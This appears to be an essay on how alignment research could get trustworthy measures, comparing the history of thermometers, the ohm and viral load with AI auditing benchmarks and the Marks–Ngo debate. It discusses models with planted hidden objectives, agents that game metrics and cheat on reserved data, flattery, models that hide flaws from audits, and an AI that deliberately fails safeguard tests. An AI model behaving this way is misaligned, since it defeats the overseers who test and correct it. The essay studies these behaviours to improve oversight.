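The alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that any measuring device automates observation, which people used to do themselves. A "thermometer" that imitated a person dipping a finger in the bath and saying "quite warm" would also automate observation, but it would be much less useful than a column of mercury. Thermometers are valuable because people noticed that one number predicts a broad class of interactions, such as which of two objects will warm up when they touch. Wentworth thinks the main way to fail at automating science is to start before understanding what makes the work valuable.

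Many alignment measures are still close to judging temperature by touch. An AI that scores a transcript for deception is imitating a person reading it. This saves people a lot of reading, but the score would be more like a thermometer reading if it also predicted how the model being scored behaves in quite different situations, or after more training. It isn't clear that any such number exists for alignment.

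AI might help to look for the missing measures. Wentworth mentions AI Feynman, a program from the physicist Max Tegmark's research group that searches data for simple structure. He says that, given readings from hundreds of sensors in a piston, it might discover that pressure, volume and temperature summarise the rest. An agent could similarly search thousands of test results from many models for a few numbers that predict the other results. Spearman did something like this when he derived a general factor from school marks, though he couldn't say what the factor was.

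Until someone finds such a regularity, the safest jobs to delegate are the ones whose results people can check without it.

### Building flawed models and writing tests

Auditing games need models with a known flaw, and these take a lot of work to build. Marks estimated that the model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that probably went into developing the method of training on invented documents, and he guessed that he could make another model of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. Even at that rate, one person would need 21 to 42 months to make 14 such models.

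Agents can do much of this work. *AuditBench* (2026) came with software that generates its flawed models and automatically checks how strongly each one shows its planted behaviour. The software creates situations that should bring out the behaviour, and an AI scores the model's responses from 0 to 10.

People can check the results fairly well because they chose which flaw to plant. They can read some of the training data, compare the model with the original, and ask it about its behaviour. Some of the AuditBench models readily disclosed their flaws when asked, though a more capable model that was hiding something presumably wouldn't. It is much harder to check whether a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident, and building more models in the same way doesn't help.

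Agents can also write the tests. Besides the investigator that searched for the hidden objective, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that designs, codes and runs a test for any behaviour a researcher names. Anthropic checked the tests on models with and without a planted behaviour, and they distinguished the two in 88% of runs. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which are also the ones people most want help with.

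*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general tool. A researcher describes a behaviour, and AI models invent scenarios, act them out with the model under test and score the transcripts. Designing and running tests of four behaviours on 16 models took only a few days.

In a test on ten models instructed to behave oddly, the tool distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but people who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model did so about as often, so there was no difference for the test to detect.

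Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best AI judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86, though they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. This shows that the judge is a good substitute for human scoring, the equivalent of the finger in Wentworth's terms.

### Looking for disagreements

Regnault discredited mercury thermometers by comparing instruments that should have agreed, which he could do without knowing any true temperatures. AI agents are well suited to this kind of tedious work. They could run 20 honesty tests on 56 models, which would take 1,120 runs and give 190 pairs of tests to compare. A person could then read transcripts from the few pairs that disagreed most.

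Gupta and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing one part of their tool at a time. In one comparison, they kept the scenarios and the judge the same but changed the AI that talked to the model under test. One of the odd models was instructed to become steadily more peppy. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about six points higher when the other AIs did. Someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instructions had hardly worked. As judges, Claude models almost always gave a transcript the same score when they reread it, while GPT-5's scores varied much more.

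Comparisons can also reveal that an instrument shares a fault with the thing it measures. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe a model's internal activations in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from models with a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but could still detect the other one. The models were very small and their fixations were artificial, but companies often use their own models to audit their own models, so they should check for the same problem.

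### Attacking metrics and replicating results

In Anthropic's first experiment with automated researchers, the agents found shortcuts that nobody had predicted. These shortcuts were a nuisance during the research, but agents could usefully look for them before anyone relies on a metric. People can check a proposed shortcut by trying it. If the score rises but the model is no better at the real task, the metric has a flaw.

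*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, used this approach. People and AI agents tried to break each task before the experts and models attempted it. Afterwards, an AI auditor searched every run for cheating, and people checked the cases it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results. None of the final entries from the newest models was flagged. But when an attack fails, the metric may still have a flaw that the attacker couldn't find.

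The attacker's success is easier to interpret when people know the right answer. Anthropic measures how hard it is for a judge to tell an audit transcript from a real conversation. Researchers know which transcripts are real, so they can check the judge's answers. Agents could use this score to make audits more realistic, although the model under test may still detect an audit that the judge mistakes for a real conversation.

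Replication is also fairly easy to check when the original result is clear. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the misaligned behaviour from a real incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditing agent received a general description of the behaviour at each of the incident's four steps, but little or no information about the setting. Using scenarios it invented, the agent reproduced the behaviour from all four steps in another model, GLM 5.2.

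Some steps took many more attempts than others. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 200, an auditor needs about 600 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agents can run that many, and a person then has to read only those where something went wrong. The auditor knew from hindsight which behaviours to look for, though, and before the incident somebody would have had to think of them.

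### Proposing new concepts

Working out what to measure is the job Wentworth considers most important, and it is also the hardest to delegate. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that alignment research is held back mainly by how hard it is to turn vague worries into precise questions. For example, researchers need a definition of deceptive alignment exact enough that they can write a test and be confident it tests the right thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the worry. In March 2026 he expected this to remain true for at least 18 months, though he admitted there was little quantitative evidence.

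AI systems have since solved dozens of open problems in mathematics, so there is some reason to doubt forecasts of what they can't do. But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, so solving them doesn't show that an AI can turn a vague worry into the right precise question.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the work of the models they tested. An AI judge sorted 540 of the models' final entries by novelty and found no important component that was missing from the existing literature, either in those entries or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' final entries had no such components either, so the tasks may not have required them.

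People can test a new concept by checking its predictions. If an AI proposed a new way to measure honesty, researchers could use it to forecast how models would behave in tests not yet run, then see whether those forecasts were more accurate than ones based on the old measures. This is slower than checking a shortcut, but it doesn't require anyone to agree beforehand that the concept is good.

### Carlsmith's bootstrapping proposal

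Carlsmith thinks automating the easier parts of alignment research could eventually help with the harder parts. Researchers would first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments expose many mistakes. They would then use the automated labour to test methods for evaluating other work, such as debate or techniques for reading a model's internals. The methods that worked would help people judge conceptual research, and so help to automate it.

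To test an evaluation method, researchers need cases where they know the right answer but the people using the method don't. Carlsmith suggests several ways to create them. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. Researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and see whether debate helps those people spot them. They could also build a simulated civilisation, ask AI forecasters what will happen in it, and run the simulation to check the forecasts.

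This would give researchers many more chances to learn which methods work. They would still have to decide whether a method that works on string theory, or on a toy civilisation, will also work on a safety assessment.

A commenter on LessWrong raised a different objection. If people can verify an important new idea once they see it, they can reward an AI for producing such ideas, and a very capable AI might find all the ones that matter. But a roughly human-level AI with a realistic amount of training might miss many of them. When it names a key concept that a paper lacks, a person can usually check, but when it says the paper looks fine, nobody can easily verify that nothing is missing. Current models had sometimes flattered the commenter in this way, by not mentioning a basic confusion.

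Carlsmith replied that companies have much the same problem when they ask an AI for a better model architecture, so alignment research may not be unusually hard in this respect. Another commenter suggested a lower standard, that the AI shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important points.

Researchers could test whether an AI meets that standard by planting mistakes for it to find. Suppose they hide 20 mistakes in a set of papers, and an AI reviewer finds 15 of them along with six that nobody planted. If it is equally good at finding both kinds, the papers originally contained about eight real mistakes, and it missed about two. Human reviewers could take the same test. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

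The estimate is reliable only if real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. It would be far too optimistic if the real mistakes came from a concept nobody had thought of, because nobody could have planted mistakes like those.

### When an AI writes the metric

So far, people have written most of the metrics that automated researchers optimise. Bowkis and colleagues think that metrics written by agents are more likely to contain flaws that people don't notice, and warn that a flaw in a metric would spread to all the research that optimises it.

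For example, an agent might write a test of honesty that gives slightly too much credit for expressing uncertainty. Other agents then try hundreds of training methods, and the methods that score best are those that teach models to hedge. The results replicate and the studies agree, because they all use the same test. If the agent had instead made a mistake in a single study, the other studies might have contradicted it. The problem could get worse if developers used the hedging models to judge the next test.

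Researchers can reduce this risk by treating an AI-written metric as a proposal and testing it before anyone optimises it. They can try it on models with planted flaws, compare it with other measures and have agents from a different company attack it. They should also keep some tests out of the agents' reach, as researchers did in Anthropic's second experiment.

### Choosing experiments with and without a score

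TasteVal gives some idea of how well AI models do research with a metric, and what happens when they lose it. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep most of the details secret. In an example task that they published but didn't use, the researcher has to choose the best training text from a huge pool of web pages in nine languages.

The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but a separate agent writes the code and runs it on one chip for up to 40 hours. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard. A model's score is

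compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed,

where both times are for reaching the same result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a result and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

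An agent this good at choosing experiments would be very useful for the jobs described above. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, and they deliberately picked tasks with fast and fairly precise scores. Alignment researchers often have to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as a solution.

To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks, telling the models that a score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The human experts never tried these harder versions, and might have done worse on them too.

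When they had no metric, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn could tell which tests were better because they had the real score.

The models also did little to check whether an improvement was real or luck, which would be dangerous in someone building a measure. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to measure this variation.

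### Testing judgement on finished research

One way to test an AI's judgement on fuzzier questions is to compare it with experts' judgement. Baig and colleagues did this with the pairs of research proposals on which they had estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, and most models did little better than guessing. But the experts could be wrong, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

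Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research that people finished after its training data ends. The model can't have read the results, but the researchers know them. The protein contest works similarly, and both have the drawback of needing new questions for every new generation of models.

The answers also have to measure good judgement. *Proof of Time* tests whether models can predict which papers will win awards or gather the most citations. *TastyBench* tests whether they can predict how fast papers will gain citations. It found that leading models were quite bad at this, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for research taste. Some papers are cited often because they are famous for being wrong, not because they are useful.

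*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 post, describes a test closer to the work itself. Models were shown only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and asked to propose up to 64 further experiments. An AI judge then checked how many of each paper's other experiments they had proposed. Between them, the models proposed all eight of the hidden experiments for one paper, but only two of seven for another.

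This may reflect the papers more than the models. Five of the seven hidden experiments in the hardest paper concerned a single technique, so models that didn't think of it lost most of the marks. A model could also propose excellent experiments that the original researchers never ran. A reader pointed out that the post had some of the models' training dates wrong. He doubted that any model had memorised the papers. He was more worried that the test used few papers and small samples, and might not have brought out the models' full ability.

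Bowkis and colleagues also propose giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a completed project, then comparing how the agents continue it with how the original team did. These records would include failed ideas, which published papers often leave out. An agent that abandoned a bad metric sooner than the team did would show some of the judgement that people need from it.

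## How long trustworthy measures took, and when alignment could have them

AI agents could do much of the work of building measures for alignment. How much time this would save depends on what made the work slow in other fields. One field had a usable score within a year, and another took two centuries.

| | First attempt | Accepted measure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | By 1646, a sealed glass thermometer | 1847, Regnault's air thermometer | About 200 years |
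| Mental tests | 1904, Spearman's general factor | By 1955 for practical use; in dispute as a quantity in 2008 | 50 years, or more than 100 |
| HIV viral load | 1989, early counts of the virus in patients' blood | 1997, the FDA's advisers accept it for full approval | 8 years |
| Tornado forecasts | Spring 1884, Finley's percentage correct | Later in 1884, Gilbert's and Peirce's scores | Less than a year |
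| Protein structure | 1994, the first blind contest | 1998, GDT-TS | 4 years |

These dates are debatable. For temperature, the count starts with a 1646 letter that describes the earliest known sealed thermometer, according to the Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales*. It could end in 1777, when the Royal Society's committee settled the boiling point, or in 1854, when Thomson defined temperature without reference to any substance. Tornado forecasting looks faster than it was, because later researchers had to reinvent the scores from 1884. Still, temperature was slow and protein structure was quick under any reasonable choice of dates.

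### Why some fields were faster

How easy experiments were to run doesn't explain why some fields took longer than others. Thermometry and psychology were the two slowest cases, even though a thermometer maker could repeat a test in an afternoon and a psychologist could test a whole class in a morning. The HIV case was faster, even though its drug trials needed hundreds of patients and many months.

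In the three faster fields, researchers eventually learned the true answer. A tornado came or it didn't, a laboratory released the protein's structure, and patients fell ill or stayed well. Physicists could not check their readings against the real temperature of a bath, so they had to rely on agreement between instruments, and they took a long time to work out which kinds of agreement were evidence of accuracy.

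Viral load could also have taken years to validate, since people with HIV may stay well for that long. Researchers avoided the wait by running the new test on blood stored since the start of an old study. *Prognosis in HIV-1 infection predicted by the quantity of virus in plasma* (1996) covers 180 men whom researchers had followed for more than ten years. Men who had more virus in their blood at the start were more likely to develop AIDS and die. The Treatment Action Group's *Viral Load Comes of Age* describes a larger retrospective survey of 1,601 men.

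AI companies could copy this by keeping every model they release and recording how each one later fails. Researchers could then run any new audit on the old models to see whether it would have predicted those failures.

Mental tests are the only one of the five cases in which the subject can react to being measured. For example, people can answer a questionnaire in ways that make them look better. This may be why psychologists are still arguing after a century. It can't be the only cause of slow progress, because temperature didn't have this problem and still took two hundred years to measure reliably.

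Some of those two hundred years were needed only because so few people studied heat in 1700. AI could shorten that kind of delay, since agents could compare hundreds of alignment tests in days. But agents can't make a model's hidden flaw cause trouble sooner, although they can watch for it more closely.

### Does understanding come first?

Temperature measurement also took a long time to become trustworthy because physicists kept changing their minds about what heat was. Perhaps a field has to understand a thing before it can measure it. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1961 that physicists usually had the theory before the measurements.

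Kuhn thought scientists rarely collect numbers and then find laws in them, though textbooks give that impression. He wrote that to find a regularity in numbers "one must normally know what regularity one is seeking" and design the instruments for it (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). Fisher notes in *Kuhn and Measurement* that Kuhn called most measurement "mopping up operations" because it fills in the details of a theory that scientists already accept.

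The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of John Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. By this law, carbon dioxide should contain exactly twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as carbon monoxide does. At first, some of the best measurements conflicted with the law. Chemists improved their methods by assuming that Dalton was right, so a chemist who got a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2 could look for a leak in the apparatus.

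Kuhn still thought measurements could count against a theory. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, is named after a joke law that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". Scientists therefore have to judge how much disagreement to tolerate. In spectroscopy they expected agreement to six or eight digits, while in the theory of stellar magnitudes they often accepted results that were off by a factor of ten. Most discrepancies disappear when people look more closely. One that persists can start a crisis, and a rival theory may then explain it.

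Disagreements between experiments can be just as hard to resolve. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge compared measurements of the speed of light. Albert Michelson had used a rotating mirror and got 299,796 km per second, give or take 4. Jean Mercier had used electric waves on a wire and got 299,700, give or take 30. Rosa and Dorsey had got 299,710, but Birge corrected this to 299,790. Physicists now put the speed at 299,792, which is within Michelson's margin of error but differs from Mercier's result by three times his margin.

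Alignment researchers can't check their instruments against a theory in this way, because they have no theory that predicts the numbers. If an audit finds that a model deceives people in 3% of conversations, nobody can say whether the right figure for such a model is 1% or 10%. Kuhn's account is also a warning, because an expectation that helps people correct a bad measurement can also lead them to spoil a good one. A company that expects its model to be safe may look harder for mistakes in an alarming audit than in a reassuring one.

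Some good measurements did come before the theory. Regnault assumed almost nothing about heat when he compared thermometers, so his results were still useful after physicists gave up the caloric theory. Viral load tests helped overturn a theory. According to i-Base's *History of viral load and different cut-offs*, most researchers thought for ten years that HIV lay dormant for several years after infection. The tests showed that the infection was progressing all along.

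### The telegraph and the ohm

The electrical standards of the 1860s are a mixed case, in which engineers needed a measure and physicists had only part of the theory. Physicists knew Ohm's law, by which the current through a wire equals the voltage divided by the wire's resistance, but they had no agreed unit of resistance. In 1843 Charles Wheatstone proposed a foot of copper wire weighing 100 grains, and five years later M. H. Jacobi sent copies of a longer wire to various physicists. Neither unit caught on, according to the IEEE Milestones Wiki's *Standardisation of the Ohm*. British engineers measured resistance in miles of copper wire, and French engineers used kilometres of iron wire.

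That was good enough for lines on poles. Undersea cables needed much better measurements, as the historian Bruce Hunt explains in *To Rule the Waves*, because engineers had to locate faults by electrical tests at the ends of the cable. If a cable has a resistance of 10 ohms per mile and an engineer on shore measures 1,200 ohms to the point where bare wire touches the sea, the fault should be 120 miles out. A 5% error in his measurement would send the repair ship six miles from the right place.

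The first Atlantic cable failed in 1858 after a month. A government-funded investigation followed, and in 1861 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on electrical standards. William Thomson, who had already worked on the absolute temperature scale, was its leading member, and James Clerk Maxwell joined the next year.

The committee could choose between two approaches. Werner von Siemens had proposed as the unit the resistance of a column of mercury one metre long and one square millimetre in cross-section. People could reproduce it without much theory, as they could Regnault's air thermometer. Wilhelm Weber had defined a unit in terms of force and motion. His unit fitted the units of energy but took delicate apparatus to measure.

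The committee chose Weber's approach and made the unit ten million times larger, so that a mile of ordinary telegraph wire had a resistance of about ten units. To find out how much actual wire made one unit, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin then spun a coil of wire around a hanging magnet while Maxwell took the readings.

In February 1865 the committee issued its standard coils, and anyone could buy a copy for £2 10s. The committee adopted the unit in 1867, 24 years after Wheatstone's foot of wire. General agreement took much longer. Jayson (2015) recounts in *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System* that 15 units of resistance were still in use in 1881. The new units had legal force in the main industrial nations only by the late 1890s. The original coils were also less stable than the committee had hoped.

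Part of this story fits Kuhn's view, because the committee relied on Ohm's law and Weber's theory. But its work also helped to produce a new theory. After measuring the ohm, Maxwell measured the ratio between two sets of electrical units and found that it was close to the speed of light. Hunt writes that this result was for a long time some of the best evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave. He also thinks the committee's work led Maxwell to express his theory in terms of measurable quantities. *Agents in the Ether*, a review in Inference of Hunt's book on the subject, describes his general view that technology advances science as often as the reverse.

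The engineers could also check whether a measurement was right, because they could see whether the fault was there when the repair ship hauled up the cable. AI companies can seldom check an audit so conclusively. They also tend to report results from their own audits, which are hard to compare. Electrical researchers had the same problem before they shared standards. *Units and Standards* (Hunt, 2020) explains that they could hardly pass on accurate measurements from one laboratory to another.

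A unit of measurement can be good enough if everyone uses the same one. The French defined the metre as a ten-millionth of the distance from the equator to the pole, and made a platinum bar meant to be that length. Later surveys showed that the bar was slightly too short, but people kept it because they mainly needed a common standard. An alignment measure also has to be accurate, because one that everyone shared could still be dangerously wrong.

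### The dispute between Marks and Ngo

In 2025 Marks and Ngo debated on LessWrong whether part of alignment research was ready for a common measure. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks proposes that researchers judge their auditing tools by how much the tools raise an AI auditor's success rate on a standard set of flawed models.

One such tool is model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Marks thinks most researchers would test a new diffing technique by trying it on some models and seeing whether the results look right. He would instead give it to an AI auditor and see whether the auditor more often discovers, for example, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned. Researchers could then compare the technique with quite different ones, such as adding random noise to a model's activations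 to bring out what it normally suppresses.

Ngo replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He argued that if somebody had given physicists a number to improve just after Galileo, most later progress would have been lost, since nobody knew which numbers mattered. He thinks the biggest advances are the hardest to plan for. Before Darwin, for example, nobody could have listed the problems in biology that evolution would solve. He also thinks it is healthy for new researchers to be unsure what to work on when a field is this confusing, and he wants them to learn to judge research for themselves.

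Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said that he sometimes complains to colleagues who propose bad problems. But he was recommending one specific metric, which he arrived at after a lot of technical work on audits, and Ngo would have to show what was wrong with that one. Marks also admitted that the metric wasn't ready. It needs many more flawed models, and these will have to change as AI systems do.

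The history gives Ngo some support. The Royal Society's committee could not have defined temperature by the heat that flows through a perfect engine, because Carnot's theory came 47 years later. Intelligence tests have made useful predictions for a century, though researchers still don't agree on what intelligence is. Doctors who judged heart drugs by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats would have done better with no metric.

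Other early metrics did no such harm. Thomson used Regnault's measurements to work out his new scale. Tal points out that the designers of atomic time kept it compatible with the older astronomical time while making it more precise. GDT-TS didn't stop protein researchers from switching to neural networks, because the score depended only on the predicted structure and contestants could use any method.

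I think Marks has the stronger argument about planted flaws, because researchers know what they planted and can see when an auditor gets it wrong. Ngo's worry applies more to natural flaws, where a misleading metric could go unnoticed for years. But his alternative is difficult too, because a field can't rely on its members' judgement alone if they disagree too much. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare proposals, the researchers' first judgements agreed about as often as they would by chance.

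### When each part of alignment could have a measure

Alignment may never have a single measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty and the quality of PhD programmes have too many aspects to measure on one scale, so people need a table of indices or different measures for different purposes. Alice's trouble explaining her job to Bob suggests that alignment is similar.

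Published forecasts are little help with dates. Africa expected people to keep turning vague worries into precise questions until at least September 2027, but he didn't say when the field would have measures it could trust. The dates below are my rough guesses, based on how long it would take to collect the evidence.

Specific failures that already have benchmarks, such as cheating on coding tasks, are the closest to having a trusted measure. The tests are easy to repeat, and people can often check whether the model really cheated, but there aren't enough tests that developers haven't trained against. I would trust a benchmark much more if outside researchers kept a private version, and several companies' models improved about as much on it as on the public one for three generations in a row. If new generations arrive about every six months, this would take about a year and a half, so it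 could happen by the end of 2028. A trusted measure of deception will probably take longer than one for cheating on code, because researchers also have to work out what the model believes.

**Planted flaws.** When researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know the true answer and can rerun the test as often as they like, but they have too few kinds of flaw. AuditBench has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. If an auditor finds the hidden behaviour in 80% of the models, and each model is an independent test, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If the auditor either succeeds on every model with a given behaviour or fails on all of them, there are effectively only 14 independent tests, and the margin is 21 points.

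A commenter on Marks's post expects this pattern, with most techniques working nearly always or hardly ever on a given model. He cares less about raising an auditor's success rate from 50% to 60% than about finding flaws that every existing method misses, and then finding a technique that reliably catches them. Marks takes the smaller gains more seriously than the commenter does.

A blind contest could show which auditors are good. For each round, laboratories that use different methods would supply models with new kinds of flaws. A score could be trusted if the same auditors kept ranking highest on it. The protein contest ran every two years and adopted its lasting score after four. Making a flawed model takes less time than determining a protein structure, so an auditing contest could run twice a year and might have a trusted score by 2029.

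Natural flaws come to light only when somebody notices a failure, so evidence comes in slowly. An auditor that catches ten out of ten failures discovered after release could still be missing as many as 26% of such flaws. If it catches 30 out of 30, the limit falls to just under 10%. If the industry finds six unrelated failures a year, collecting 30 will take five years, until about the end of 2031. Several incidents with the same cause would count as only one. Companies could shorten the wait by giving researchers access to old models whose failures are already known.

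The most convincing sign that alignment has trustworthy measures would be a record of public predictions. Before each release, auditors would publish how the model was likely to misbehave, and other people would later check whether they were right. Even then, we would learn little about flaws that nobody ever notices.

**Systems more capable than their judges.** The important conditions are missing here, because nobody can safely wait to see whether the system causes a disaster, and the system may behave differently because it is being tested. Another commenter on Marks's post would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if it passed an audit that had previously found every planted flaw, because a capable model might exploit the audit's blind spots.

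A third commenter distinguishes a metric that can guide research now from one that will still work when dangerous systems exist. He thinks AI control, which tries to stop even a scheming AI from causing harm, has a better chance of producing a metric of the second kind. Developers can test their safeguards by asking an AI to get past them, without first finding out its goals. But an AI that deliberately failed would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

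Researchers would have some reason to trust weaker judges' assessments of stronger models if they tested the judges on questions whose answers came out later. The judges would have to be right as often as they claimed, even as the gap in ability grew and the models learned to deceive them. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the largest gap tested to the one that mattered. I can't say when alignment could reach this point, because none of the older fields had to measure something that might outwit the people measuring it.

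### The trouble with learning from successes

Half a dozen cases are too few to show which conditions were essential. The faster fields had true answers to check against, but most of them also had modern institutions to organise the work. Finley's critics were the fastest of all without such institutions, but one exception is only weak evidence that true answers mattered more.

The cases are also a biased sample, because most are famous for having worked. The median time in the table is eight years, but adding five failures, such as Wedgwood's clay and the suppression of extra heartbeats, would make half of the entries "never". Many measures never get a proper test, including more than half of the surrogates for chronic diseases that MDedge reported on.

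AI did not do the work in any of these cases until the measure was in place. AlphaFold 2 did very well on a score that people had used for two decades, but that is little evidence of how well AI would choose the score. Agents might do years of experiments in weeks, which would make the old durations far too pessimistic as estimates for alignment. They might also produce flawed measures faster than people can check them.

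Finally, the older fields measured things that stayed the same. Water boils today as it did for Cavendish, and a protein folds the same way in every round of the contest. AI models change within months, partly because developers train them to do better on the previous round of tests. If a measure takes five years to validate, most of the models used to validate it will no longer be in use.
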